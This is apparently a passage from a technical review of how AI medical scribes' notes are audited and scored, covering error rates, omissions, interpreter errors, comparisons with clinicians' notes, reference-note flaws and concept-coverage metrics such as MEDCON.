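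Two companies have also found that the error rates measured in their own products depend on how the notes are checked, according to Fox and colleagues. When Vachhani and colleagues (2026) accepted clinically reasonable inferences as supported, the share of notes with flagged content fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. In Bergman and colleagues (2026), an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the same notes.

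Audits are hard to compare, especially on omissions. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors that Fox and colleagues verified, compared with 54% to 86% in the audits they cite. The 86% figure comes from Kernberg and colleagues (2024), who tested ChatGPT-4 on transcripts instead of testing a commercial scribe.

The strict panel upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can settle most suspected fabrications by searching the transcript. To uphold an omission, the reviewer must also decide that the missing fact belonged in the note, and a reviewer under strict instructions rejects the omission if there is any doubt about that. The panel also rejected an omission if the fact appeared anywhere in the note, even where a reader would be unlikely to look.

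Strictness can't explain the whole gap, though. Under the lenient instruction, omissions made up only 28.2% of the upheld errors. They were 31.1% of the suspected errors in the sample, so even a reviewer who upheld every suspected error would have reported a share far below 54%. The rest of the gap must come from how the models searched for errors, from differences between the scribes, or both. Differences between products can be large, since Biro's two products were 29 percentage points apart with the same reviewers.

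The results look much more alike when both are expressed as the share of notes with an omission. Fox and colleagues found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes, and the physicians in Taylor's pilot reported one in 18%. The similarity could be a coincidence, since the two teams worked so differently. Still, it means that the low omission share in the census is no reason to think newer scribes have stopped leaving things out.

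### How often notes reverse a finding

Most of these audits have no separate count of negation errors. In Biro's scheme, for instance, a reversed symptom would probably fall under "wrong output", along with mistakes such as linking a detail to the wrong test. Two teams did count reversals separately.

Asgari and colleagues classified 56 of the 191 inventions they found as negations, or about one for every eight notes. Most were in the plan. The researchers considered negations the most worrying kind of invention, because a negation contradicts what somebody said and a later reader can't tell which version is true. The category covers text that "negates a clinically relevant fact", which clearly includes a reported symptom written up as denied. It may not include a denied symptom written up as reported, so a reviewer could have classified the false arm pain in the invented draft as a fabrication.

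Fox and colleagues looked for reversals in both directions and found 167 suspected cases, of which the strict panel upheld 24. Even if each was in a different note, they would affect only 4.2% of the 565 notes. A more lenient reviewer would have upheld more, and the general search may have found others. Reversals were also clustered, with 16 findings in which notes wrongly recorded swelling or redness as absent coming from just four consultations.

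Neither team reported what share of the symptoms that patients denied ended up in the notes as present. That would require a count of all the denials, including those the scribe recorded correctly. The noise experiments by Jiang and colleagues come close, but they counted flipped findings in transcripts, not in notes. There is therefore still no good estimate of the chance that a scribe will record a denied symptom as present.

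### Errors that start with an interpreter

AI scribes can also reproduce an interpreter's mistakes. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues wrote five scenarios in which an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient talk through an interpreter. They planted 20 interpreter errors in the scenarios, recorded medical students acting them out, and ran the recordings through two AI scribes.

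One product carried 11 of the 20 errors (55%) into its notes, and the other carried 12 (60%). Errors in interpreting the patient's words were much more likely to end up in the notes. The first product repeated 8 of these 10 errors and the second repeated all 10, compared with 3 and 2 of the 10 errors in interpreting the clinician's words. This is probably because the products could often use the clinician's original English. One product sometimes recovered what the patient had said in Spanish, including a mention of wheezing that the interpreter had left out.

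Some of the errors became false denials. In one scene, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and both products recorded that the patient had denied having either, although nobody had asked the patient about black stools, which can be a sign of bleeding in the gut. In another scene, the patient reported poor hearing and ringing in one ear. The interpreter mentioned only the ringing, and one note added "no other hearing problems".

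It is debatable whether the interpreter or the scribe caused these false denials. If they don't count as interpreter errors carried into the note, the rates fall to 45% and 55%. The study used only 20 planted errors and tested product versions from August 2025, so neither set of percentages is precise. But it identifies a weakness in the usual safeguard, because a clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language can't correct the note from memory.

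### How the notes compare with those clinicians write

Moramarco and colleagues (2022), whom Asgari and colleagues cite, found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI scribe needs to know whether its notes are better or worse than those written by people, but direct comparisons have produced conflicting results.

UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes the largest comparison, in which Veterans Health Administration researchers gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters, who didn't know who or what had written each note, scored the notes for qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits.

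NEJM Clinician reports that two of the recordings included accented speech, one had background noise, and in one both speakers wore masks. The clinicians worked from the same recordings, so this was a fair test of listening and writing, but not of ordinary clinic notes, which doctors often write between patients or at the end of the day. The scores also measure general quality rather than the number of dangerous errors.

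*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian hospital trial in which an AI scribe ran in the background at five outpatient clinics while doctors wrote their usual notes. A senior clinician scored 18 pairs of notes with the help of the transcripts. The AI drafts scored higher, averaging 37.1 out of 40, compared with 34.6 for the doctors' notes.

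Most of the difference came from completeness and organisation. For thoroughness, which includes freedom from omissions, the AI drafts scored 4.56 out of 5 and the doctors' notes 3.94. The doctors' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy, at 4.83 to 4.67. This fits the idea that an AI scribe records details that a busy doctor doesn't bother to type, but also introduces a few more false statements. But 18 pairs is a small sample, and the only scorer belonged to the project team.

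Of the 43 hospital staff who answered a survey about their own use of the scribe, 88% said it produced good notes, but 47% had seen it invent content, including drug allergies and medications. These results are compatible, since a note can be better than usual overall and still contain a dangerous error.

Asgari and colleagues made a similar comparison by having clinicians write notes from transcripts. The clinicians' notes had slightly more invented details than the model's but fewer omissions, almost the reverse of the Australian result. The clinicians had the full text in front of them, so they were less likely to forget things than a doctor who has just seen a patient.

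The same researchers also concluded that their best instructions had brought GPT-4 below human error rates. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because they compared their own count of major errors with Moramarco and colleagues' average of one error and four omissions, which they don't describe as limited to major ones. The two sets of figures also came from different reviewers, and changing reviewers can shift a rate by more than the gap between those figures.

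A comparison within one study avoids that problem. Fox and colleagues cite one by a scribe vendor, in which reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The reviewers' standard may have been too strict, but it applied to both sets of notes, so the 11-point difference is more informative than either rate. "Invented" content can include things a doctor knew but didn't say aloud, such as a detail from the patient's record, which may partly explain the 20%.

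Emergency departments sometimes use human scribes, who follow the doctor and type notes, instead of software. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026) describes a pilot with 710 visits in which the AI's notes on adults were similar in quality to human scribes' notes, but its notes on children were worse.

Other favourable reports rely on how much clinicians changed the drafts. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, concluded that their scribe saved time without lowering note quality. Clinicians reported editing less than a quarter of the text in 83.7% of notes. Such light editing is encouraging if the clinicians read the drafts carefully, but they would also have edited lightly if they had missed the errors.

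Randomised trials could give a more reliable answer, but the two in Wolfe and Welsh's review mainly measured documentation time, workload and burnout. In one, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. They surveyed the physicians about errors but did not check the notes against the conversations.

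## Choosing what to compare the note against

Counting what a note leaves out requires a list of what it should contain. The invented draft was scored against a list of eight facts, and a different list would have produced a different score. Researchers mostly take such a list from one of four sources.

| Basis for comparison | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reference note by a clinician | Reflects a professional's view of what is worth recording | May itself contain omissions and errors |
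| Transcript | Contains everything people said | Mixes clinical facts with small talk |
| Fact sheet that a language model extracts from the transcript | Quick to produce for many consultations | The model decides what matters |
| Checklist that a clinician writes from the recording | Every reviewer works from the same list | Takes about an hour per consultation |

### Two public collections of consultations

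Recordings of real consultations are confidential, so researchers often use acted ones. Fox and colleagues took most of their material from two public collections, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench.

*PriMock57* (Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues, 2022) describes 57 UK primary care consultations held over telemedicine software. Seven clinicians took part, and 57 actors played the patients. Each actor studied a case card that listed the patient's symptoms, medical history and drugs, and the symptoms to deny. The consultations lasted nine minutes on average. After each consultation, the clinician wrote a note as they would for a real appointment, and these are the collection's reference notes.

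*ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of 207 US consultations. A doctor and a lay volunteer acted out 112 of them from a list of symptoms. Medical experts created the other 95, in which the doctor also gives commands to a voice assistant or talks to a scribe. Software drafted the reference notes, and experts such as physicians and medical scribes checked and rewrote them. The material was originally made for marketing demonstrations, and the notes included made-up details such as blood pressure readings to look realistic. Annotators marked text with no basis in the conversation, and the researchers removed it.

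Yim and colleagues compared 20 acted consultations from ACI-Bench with 163 real family medicine visits. The real conversations were about 25% longer, and the examination sections of their notes were three times as long. Each PriMock57 case card centres on one complaint, whereas US office visits covered a median of six topics in a study cited in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024).

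Real notes can also be much more selective. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports on 45 recorded rehabilitation sessions in which the therapist wrote about one word for every 13 spoken. In ACI-Bench, the notes have about one word for every 2.5 spoken, so the benchmark does little to test whether a scribe can choose what to leave out.

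### When the reference note is wrong

A clinician's note is a convenient reference because clinics already have one for most visits. But if the clinician forgot to include something, the reference will be missing it too.

If the invented reference note had left out the penicillin allergy, it would contain seven facts instead of eight, and the draft's omission of the allergy would not count as an error. Recall would rise from 4 out of 8 (50%) to 4 out of 7 (57%) with no change to the draft.

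Suppose another scribe produces the same draft plus the sentence "Allergic to penicillin." This draft is safer, but the allergy looks made up when the draft is compared against the faulty reference.

| Reference note | F1 of the original draft | F1 of the draft with the allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the allergy | 57% | 67% |
| Leaves out the allergy | 62% | 57% |

With the faulty reference, a buyer would choose the more dangerous scribe.

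Fox and colleagues had a language model compare 98 reference notes with their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how someone understands or manages the patient's condition. Notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

| Material discrepancies | PriMock57 (53 notes) | ACI-Bench (45 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | 310 | 185 |
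| Error | 139 | 57 |
| Statement without support in the transcript | 60 | 42 |
| Uncertainty turned into fact | 57 | 36 |
| Total | 566 | 320 |

In one case, a clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

The paper's appendix warns against relying on the figure of 100%, because a single model did the audit and applied a strict standard. PriMock57's notes are also brief by design, so a model looking for missing facts will find many. In the audit's favour, the appendix reports that the same extraction method recovered almost all the known facts in an earlier test. That test showed that the method rarely misses facts, but it didn't show whether every fact it finds belongs in a note.

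Fox and colleagues counted an AI scribe's error only if their strict panel upheld it, but they did not apply this check to the clinicians' notes. The failure rates, 100% for the clinicians' notes and 31.3% for the scribes' notes, therefore don't show that clinicians write worse notes than AI scribes.

Doctors have found fewer faults in PriMock57's notes, but still several per note. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) asked five GPs to check notes against the recordings. They did not tell the GPs that a clinician had written one of the five notes for each consultation. The GPs found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions per clinician's note, and Asgari and colleagues used these averages as the human error rate when comparing GPT-4 with clinicians.

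According to one of these notes, a patient's wife and children were also vomiting, but the patient had mentioned only one child. A senior clinician agreed that this was a mistake but found nothing wrong with another note that the GPs had marked as faulty, because the supposed errors were conditions the consulting doctor had reasonably inferred.

Notes of real visits have similar problems. Weiner and colleagues compared 49 recorded visits to US veterans' clinics with the clinicians' notes, and judged that only 15 notes fully covered the medical issues patients had raised. They also cite an earlier project in which actors posing as patients secretly recorded 105 visits. The doctors' notes left out 455 findings and included 181 false ones, or 4.3 and 1.7 per visit. These figures are close to the GPs' counts for PriMock57, so the faults in PriMock57's reference notes probably don't come from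 the acting.

### Using the transcript directly

Comparing the draft with the transcript avoids the clinician's omissions, but someone still has to decide which parts of the conversation belong in the note. In the real visits Yim and colleagues examined, only 34% of transcript sentences had a counterpart in the note.

Reviewers often disagree about what counts as an omission. The GPs in the study by Moramarco and colleagues worked from the recordings and their own notes, without a shared list of what the note should contain. Their agreement on the number of omissions was only 0.374 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some GPs expected a thorough record, while others wanted only the most important facts.

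The transcript may also be wrong. In an example from Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, Google's speech recogniser turned "fexofenadine", an allergy drug, into "fix the penalty in". A reviewer would notice that error, but not a missing "no". If the scribe's own transcript had left out the invented patient's "No" to the question about arm pain, the false "arm pain" in the draft could look correct. A fair test therefore needs the recording or a transcript that a person has checked. This is one reason PriMock57 includes transcripts typed by people.

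### Extracting a fact sheet

A fact sheet turns the transcript into a list that reviewers or software can check. Fox and colleagues had a language model write one for each consultation from the transcript alone, so that no existing note could influence it. Each sheet has three parts:

- facts that a complete note must contain
- false claims that a scribe could plausibly make
- moments in the conversation that a scribe could easily get wrong

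Each required fact must be a single statement with a supporting quotation of up to 25 words. If the patient was unsure, the sheet must show that doubt, so it would list the invented patient's fever as a "possible fever".

Three separate model calls then check the sheet. One looks for facts nobody said, another for trivial entries and important gaps, and another for information from outside the transcript. The model may revise a sheet once, and the researchers discard it if serious problems remain.

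The method worked poorly on PriMock57 at first, and 19 of the 57 sheets failed. The model had turned garbled speech into firm facts and padded the lists with conversational detail. Some files also included a line from the actor's case card, which described what the actor was supposed to complain of, not what the actor said. The researchers rewrote the instructions, removed the line and allowed themselves to delete disputed entries from the list of false claims. Four sheets still failed, so the audit covers 53 PriMock57 notes.

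They tested the method on 30 consultations they had written themselves, each with its own list of facts. The model saw only the transcripts. Three of its sheets failed the checks, and the other 27 contained 646 of the 650 facts on the authors' lists (99.4%). The model also found 13 important facts the authors had overlooked, mostly pertinent negatives and advice about when to seek help.

This is good evidence that the sheets leave out very little, at least for scripted conversations, which are tidier than the recordings that caused problems earlier. It is weaker evidence that the sheets contain the right items. Before a second pass shortened them, the model's lists were much longer than the authors', and the paper describes the lack of independent clinical judgement about the omissions as its main unresolved question.

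The researchers also used the sheets to repair the reference notes, which they needed to test model judges (language models that read a transcript and a note and report errors). The repairs averaged 18.7 edits per PriMock57 note and 15.7 per ACI-Bench note, but 17 of the 98 repaired notes still failed the strictest check.

### Writing a checklist for each consultation

In *Consultation Checklists*, Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022) proposed comparing the note against a list of facts written by a clinician. The clinician listens to the recording, writes down every fact that came up, and marks each one as critical, non-critical or irrelevant. The list includes irrelevant facts so that reviewers don't mistake them for inventions if they appear in the note.

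Reviewers then compare the draft with the checklist without listening to the recording. They can calculate precision and recall both for the whole list and for critical items alone, so that minor details don't hide a missing allergy.

The checklist made reviewers more consistent. Three clinicians used it to assess drafts from 20 real consultations. Their agreement on whether each item was present was 0.739 (Krippendorff's alpha). Agreement on the number of missing items was 0.969, compared with 0.374 for the GPs who had no checklist. The two groups reviewed different consultations, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. The clinicians agreed less about how important the draft's items were (0.522).

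Checklists also improved automatic scoring. ROUGE-L's rank correlation with the clinicians' ratings was 0.431 when the reference was a clinician's note and 0.636 when it was the checklist.

The main drawback of checklists is the time they take. A checklist for a ten-minute consultation had 56 items on average and took about an hour to write, and reviewers then needed about 15 minutes for each draft. A hospital comparing several scribes on the same recordings can reuse the checklists, but it couldn't write one for every patient.

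A checklist can also leave out details. After listening to the recordings, the reviewers changed 3.91% of their verdicts on whether a statement was correct. Most changed from incorrect to correct, because the draft contained something true that the checklist lacked.

Different clinicians also write different checklists. Two clinicians each wrote checklists for the same ten PriMock57 consultations. The second clinician's lists contained 93.7% of the first's items, but the first's contained only 78.3% of the second's. For a patient with a swollen elbow, one wrote "no known family history of rheumatoid arthritis" and the other wrote that the patient was unsure. A draft that says "No family history of rheumatoid arthritis" might pass against one checklist and fail against the other.

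Some researchers compare the note against a shorter list of key elements. For *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg and colleagues had two clinical experts work together to list the key elements of each of 14 simulated visits, using the transcripts and the original storyboards. This takes less work per visit than listing everything, but the score doesn't count the omission of anything the experts left off the list.

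### Information that nobody says aloud

Reference notes can also contain too much, because doctors often record what they see, feel and measure without saying it aloud. One PriMock57 note includes "Looks well, not in pain", which the clinician could judge by seeing the patient on screen but a scribe working only from sound could not.

Suppose the doctor in the invented consultation looked at the patient's legs and recorded "No leg swelling" without saying anything. The reference note would then contain nine facts, and the draft's recall would fall from 50% to 44%. The final note needs this finding, but the scribe had no way of knowing it. A scribe that wrote "No leg swelling" would be guessing, and scoring against this reference would count the guess as correct.

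Hossain and colleagues measured the effect in their rehabilitation sessions while testing a way to revise drafts. Five language models judged whether the transcript supported each of 862 claims in the therapists' notes. By majority vote, they found no support for 475 claims (55%). Many of these were about things the therapist had seen or measured, such as how far the patient walked and how much help they needed.

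The drafts of one AI model, Qwen3-235B, contained 64.1% of the claims that the transcript supported and 17.3% of the claims it did not support. Its overall recall of about 39% makes it look much worse at capturing what was said than it was. The gap between the first two figures is uncertain, because the five judges agreed unanimously on fewer than half of the claims. Rehabilitation also involves an unusual amount of physical observation. In the real family medicine visits that Yim and colleagues studied, 84% of note sentences had a counterpart in the transcript, and some of the other 16% were only headings.

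Some information that appears in a note but not in the transcript isn't a genuine observation. In nearly half of the notes they reviewed, Weiner and colleagues found information that they expected to be in the transcript but wasn't. They suspect that templates were partly responsible. ACI-Bench's original notes had the same problem. For example, "Denies ear pain, hearing loss, or discharge" had no basis in the conversation. If a reference note keeps such a line, a scribe loses marks for correctly leaving it out.

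Yim and colleagues deleted unsupported text from the reference notes. That makes the comparison fairer to the AI scribe, but the score no longer reflects how much the doctor will have to add. Hossain and colleagues kept the text and reported recall separately for spoken and unspoken information, which measures both the scribe's performance and what the doctor will have to add. Doctors can also reduce the amount of unsupported text by saying their findings aloud. In 40 of the ACI-Bench consultations, the doctor speaks to a scribe as well as to the patient, and can dictate the physical examination after the visit.

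## Measuring coverage with a medical dictionary

A clinician needs about an hour to write a full checklist for a ten-minute consultation, but software can make a cruder list in seconds. It looks up the words of the reference note in a medical dictionary, lists the symptoms, diseases and drugs it recognises, and does the same for the draft. It then calculates concept coverage, which is the share of the reference's medical concepts that also appear in the draft.

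Unlike ROUGE, this method doesn't penalise a summary for changing "Breathless" to "Short of breath".

### One code for many names

The usual dictionary is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine maintains. It combines vocabularies such as SNOMED CT for clinical terms, RxNorm for drugs and LOINC for laboratory tests. Each distinct clinical meaning is a medical concept, and all the names for it share one code, whichever vocabulary they come from. For example, "breathlessness", "shortness of breath" and "dyspnea" all have the code C0013404.

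The UMLS is very large. *Leaps Beyond the Seen* (2025) uses only its SNOMED CT concepts, and there are still about 443,000 of them. The UMLS sorts its concepts into 15 broad semantic groups, such as anatomy, disorders (which include symptoms), and chemicals and drugs.

A program then has to find these concepts in ordinary sentences. QuickUMLS, a package that Soldaini and Goharian published in 2016, does this by comparing strings of letters:

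1. It splits the note into words and lists every run of neighbouring words up to a set length. "Reports breathlessness and arm pain" gives "breathlessness", "arm", "pain", "arm pain" and several others.
2. It drops runs that are unlikely to be medical terms, such as "and" on its own.
3. It compares the remaining runs with the names in the UMLS and accepts close spellings. One way to measure closeness is to break both strings into overlapping groups of three letters. "Coughs" gives *cou*, *oug*, *ugh* and *ghs*, and "cough" gives the first three of these, so the overlap is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. The user decides how much overlap is enough.
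4. It looks up the code and semantic group of each matching name and discards any groups the user doesn't want.
5. If two matches cover the same words, it keeps the better one, so "arm pain" replaces "arm" and "pain".

The result is a set of codes. Each concept counts once, however often the note mentions it, and the set contains no information about the words around each mention.

### Concept recall, precision and F1

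In 2020, Joshi and colleagues defined coverage scores that several later teams reused. For consultation $n$ out of $N$, let $C^{(n)}$ be the set of concepts in the reference note and $\hat{C}^{(n)}$ the set in the draft. The set $\hat{C}^{(n)} \cap C^{(n)}$ contains the concepts that appear in both, and vertical bars around a set denote the number of concepts in it.

$$\text{concept recall} = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} |\hat{C}^{(n)} \cap C^{(n)}|}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} |C^{(n)}|}$$

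$$\text{concept precision} = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} |\hat{C}^{(n)} \cap C^{(n)}|}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} |\hat{C}^{(n)}|}$$

Concept F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Both use counts added up across all the notes before dividing. Suppose one draft contains 6 of the 8 concepts in its reference, and another contains neither of the 2 in its reference. Recall is then 6 out of 10, or 0.60, whereas averaging the two notes' separate recalls (0.75 and 0) would give 0.375.

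In 2023, Yim and colleagues published a similar score, MEDCON, together with ACI-Bench. QuickUMLS extracts the concepts from both notes, and MEDCON is the F1 of the two sets. To keep the score clinically relevant, they counted only concepts in seven semantic groups: anatomy, chemicals and drugs, devices, disorders, genes and molecular sequences, phenomena, and physiology. Without a filter like this, "father" would count as a concept, because the UMLS has a code for it.

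### Scoring the invented draft

The invented reference note contains eight concepts that MEDCON would count, and the draft contains six. The table assumes that the matcher recognises every phrase correctly.

| Concept | Reference note | Draft note | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tightness | "chest tightness" | "chest tightness" | Yes |
| Breathlessness | "Breathless" | "breathlessness" | Yes |
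| Arm pain | "No arm pain" | "arm pain" | Yes |
| Cough | "No cough" | "No cough" | Yes |
| Fever | "Possible fever" | Missing | No |
| Penicillin allergy | "Allergic to penicillin" | Missing | No |
| Ramipril | "Stopped ramipril" | "Takes ramipril" | Yes |
| Heart attack | "Father had a heart attack" | "Father had a heart attack" | Yes |

Recall is 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Precision is 6 out of 6, or 1.00, because every concept in the draft also appears in the reference. F1 is therefore:

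$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1.00 \times 0.75}{1.00 + 0.75} = 0.86$$

Comparing facts instead of concepts gave the same draft an F1 of only 0.57. The gap comes entirely from the arm pain and the ramipril. The concept comparison counts them as matches because both notes mention them, even though the draft reverses the arm pain finding and lists a drug the patient no longer takes. If the scribe corrected both statements, the concept score would still be 0.86.

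Deleting the false statement about arm pain would lower the F1 score to 0.77, because the draft would then have five of the eight concepts. A developer who tuned a scribe to maximise this score would have a reason to keep the false symptom in.

The missing allergy lowers the score, and the comparison shows which concepts are missing. The score can also reflect some commission errors. One of the scribes that Fox and colleagues audited replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine. If the reference note listed ibuprofen, its absence would lower recall and the added nifedipine would lower precision. But the score doesn't change if the draft mentions the right concept and gets the details wrong.

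### Details that a set of codes loses

Yim and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that MEDCON includes neither weights nor assertion status (whether a finding is present, absent or uncertain). Joshi and colleagues used a separate score, negation F1, for findings marked as absent.

A set of codes also doesn't record how concepts are connected. In one exchange from Joshi and colleagues, a patient had taken the acne drug isotretinoin but had been off it for five months, and was taking nothing for bradycardia, a slow heartbeat. One model's summary described the patient as "off of bradycardia for last 5 months". This nonsensical summary had better concept coverage than another model's because it mentioned acne, bradycardia and isotretinoin. The other summary correctly reported the acne treatment and when it stopped, but left out the bradycardia.

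Errors about people and doses can also go undetected. If the invented draft had recorded the father's heart attack as the patient's own, "heart attack" would still match. A draft with ten times the right dose of ramipril would normally match too, since the matcher checks for the drug's name.

Every concept also has equal weight. Suppose another draft includes the penicillin allergy and the possible fever but leaves out the cough and the breathlessness. It still has six of the eight concepts, so it also scores 0.86. A colleague would probably much rather have the note with the allergy. Researchers could give critical concepts more weight, but somebody would first have to decide which ones are critical, which removes much of the advantage of an automatic score.

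### Mistakes in the matching

Real matchers, unlike the perfect one assumed so far, miss concepts, especially when patients or summaries use everyday language. *Generating medically-accurate summaries of patient-provider dialogue* (Nair, Schumacher and Kannan, 2023) includes two AI summaries of the same consultation about a urinary infection. One has "no hematuria" where the other has no blood in the urine, and a matcher can link these through the UMLS, which lists both names. The first also has "no vulvar pruritus" where the other has "the outer part of her vagina does not itch". A string matcher would probably find "vagina" and "itch" in the longer version and treat them as two unrelated concepts, although the two phrases mean the same thing.

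Ambiguous words cause the opposite problem, because one string can have several codes. The phrase "feels cold" may receive the code for the common cold. If only the draft contains the word, the matcher adds an illness that nobody mentioned, which lowers precision. If the reference note uses "cold" for the illness and the draft uses it for the temperature, the two may be wrongly matched.

Henry and Gong (2026), in *KOSMOS*, warn that fitting a vague remark to a precise concept can add detail that the conversation doesn't support. ACI-Bench's reference notes contain some of this detail. When Yim and colleagues removed unsupported text from the notes, they didn't mark cases where the note was merely more specific than the conversation, such as "diabetes type II" for "diabetes". Because the two terms have different codes in the UMLS, a scribe that faithfully writes "diabetes" can lose recall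 for missing type 2 diabetes and precision for adding diabetes.

MEDCON also leaves out the semantic groups for procedures and activities, so it would not detect a missing ECG or physiotherapy referral. It would give a draft no credit for recording exercises correctly. Hossain and colleagues point out that procedures and activities make up most of a therapy note, which is why MEDCON scores are low for their rehabilitation sessions.

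The score also depends on the UMLS release, because the matcher finds a different number of concepts with each one. No 2019 release contains COVID-19, for example. Hossain and colleagues used the 2022 release throughout so that their scores would be comparable with one another. A buyer comparing two vendors' MEDCON scores would need to know that both used the same release and matcher settings.

Finally, researchers have to decide what to do with notes that contain no concepts. Such notes are unlikely for a full consultation but common for short exchanges. For example, one doctor's summary in Joshi and colleagues' data records only that the patient had been lifting heavy weights for a month and took a break that week.

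In *Adding more data does not always help* (Nair, Katariya and colleagues, 2021), an exchange scored zero if the software found no concepts in it, even if the summary was identical to the reference. A perfect set of summaries would therefore have reached a concept F1 of 0.63, which implies that about 37% of the exchanges had no detectable concepts. The best model scored 0.44, about 70% of that maximum. Adding up the counts over all the exchanges before dividing avoids the problem, since an exchange with no concepts adds nothing to either sum.

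### Replacing the dictionary with a language model

A language model can recognise that two phrases mean the same thing even if no dictionary lists them together. The 2023 study by Nair and colleagues was an early test of this. It used OpenAI's GPT-3 for both the extraction and the matching, on 100 typed consultations from Curai Health, the telemedicine company where the team worked.

Each summary had six sections, and the researchers scored four of them: pertinent positives, pertinent negatives, pertinent unknowns (things the patient was unsure about) and medical history. For each of these sections, GPT-3 listed the concepts in the reference and in the AI summary. The researchers then used a second prompt to have GPT-3 identify which concepts from each text appeared in the other, counting rewordings as matches.

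$$\text{GPT-recall} = \frac{TP_{\text{ref}}}{TP_{\text{ref}} + FN} \qquad \text{GPT-precision} = \frac{TP_{\text{draft}}}{TP_{\text{draft}} + FP}$$

$TP_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of reference concepts that GPT-3 found in the summary, and $FN$ is the number it didn't find. $TP_{\text{draft}}$ is the number of summary concepts that it found in the reference, and $FP$ is the number it didn't find. The two $TP$ counts can differ because one text may have "nausea and vomiting" as a single item while the other lists them separately. Using separate counts prevents either score from going above 1.

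In one of the paper's examples, the summary has "back pain" and the reference has "some pain in the backside". The researchers want these to match, and object that verbatim matching would reject them. But "backside" usually means the buttocks, so a doctor might want to check before treating them as the same complaint. A model that is good at matching phrases with different wording can also wrongly match phrases with different meanings.

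Comparing section by section can also lower the scores when a draft reverses a symptom. If the invented notes used these headings, the reference would list arm pain and cough under pertinent negatives, while the draft would list only cough there and put arm pain under pertinent positives. Recall for the negatives would be 1 out of 2, and precision for the positives would be 2 out of 3. This works only because the headings separate what the patient reported from what the patient denied, which SOAP headings don't do. Even then, ramipril would still match under medical history.

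The researchers used the scores to compare two ways of writing the summary. In the simple version, GPT-3 wrote the summary from a single prompt. In the multi-stage version, GPT-3 first listed the medical concepts, marked each as present, absent or unknown, and then used the list while writing. The table gives GPT-F1 for the simple version and the best multi-stage version.

| Section | Single prompt | Best multi-stage version |
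|---|---|---|
| Pertinent positives | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| Pertinent negatives | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| Pertinent unknowns | 45.4 | 55.8 |
| Medical history | 43.9 | 50.4 |
| Average | 58.5 | 62.3 |

Listing the concepts first helped with uncertain answers and medical history, but not with the symptoms that patients clearly reported or denied.

Four doctors also judged summaries of 50 of the consultations and preferred the multi-stage summaries to the simple ones by 66% to 34%. The multi-stage version they saw was not the one in the table. Its automatic score averaged 58.7, almost the same as the simple version's 58.5, so the score barely reflected the doctors' clear preference.

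A summary can cover most of the concepts in a consultation and still be dangerous. The doctors found that 88% of the multi-stage summaries captured all or most of the relevant information, but 28% contained incorrect information that could harm the patient if another clinician acted on it. According to the paper, many of these cases resulted from symptoms marked as absent when they were present, and from missed medication allergies.

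GPT-3 wrote the summaries, extracted the concepts and identified which ones matched. The reference summaries also began as drafts by an earlier version, which physicians then corrected, so the AI summaries may have resembled them more closely than they would have resembled notes that doctors wrote from scratch. The models are long outdated, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the method of extracting items and then checking each one is still in use.

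### Scores in 2025 and 2026

MEDCON scores on ACI-Bench can be compared across several years. The table gives results for the same 40 consultations, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first three results are from Yim and colleagues, and the others are from Henry and Gong.

| Text scored as the note | MEDCON |
|---|---|
| Another patient's note | 33.3 |
| The whole transcript, copied | 55.7 |
| GPT-4's note (2023) | 57.8 |
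| GPT-4-turbo's note | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.2's note | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.2's note, with a list of concepts and their relationships as well as the transcript | 61.8 |

The first two rows make the other scores look less impressive. For the first, software searched the training data for the consultation with the most similar concepts and used that other patient's note, which scored 33.3. The second row is the unsummarised transcript, which scored only about two points less than GPT-4. The transcript mentions nearly everything that belongs in the note, so it probably gains enough recall to make up for all the irrelevant concepts.

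MEDCON misses much of the improvement in newer models. Henry and Gong gave GPT-4-turbo and GPT-5.2 the same instructions and compared them on three sets of 40 consultations. The average MEDCON score rose only from 57.2 to 59.8. They also had a language model break the reference notes into individual claims and check which ones appeared in the drafts. By that measure, coverage rose from 62.75% to 81.48%. The share of claims in the drafts that the transcript didn't support fell from 4.37% to 0.58%.

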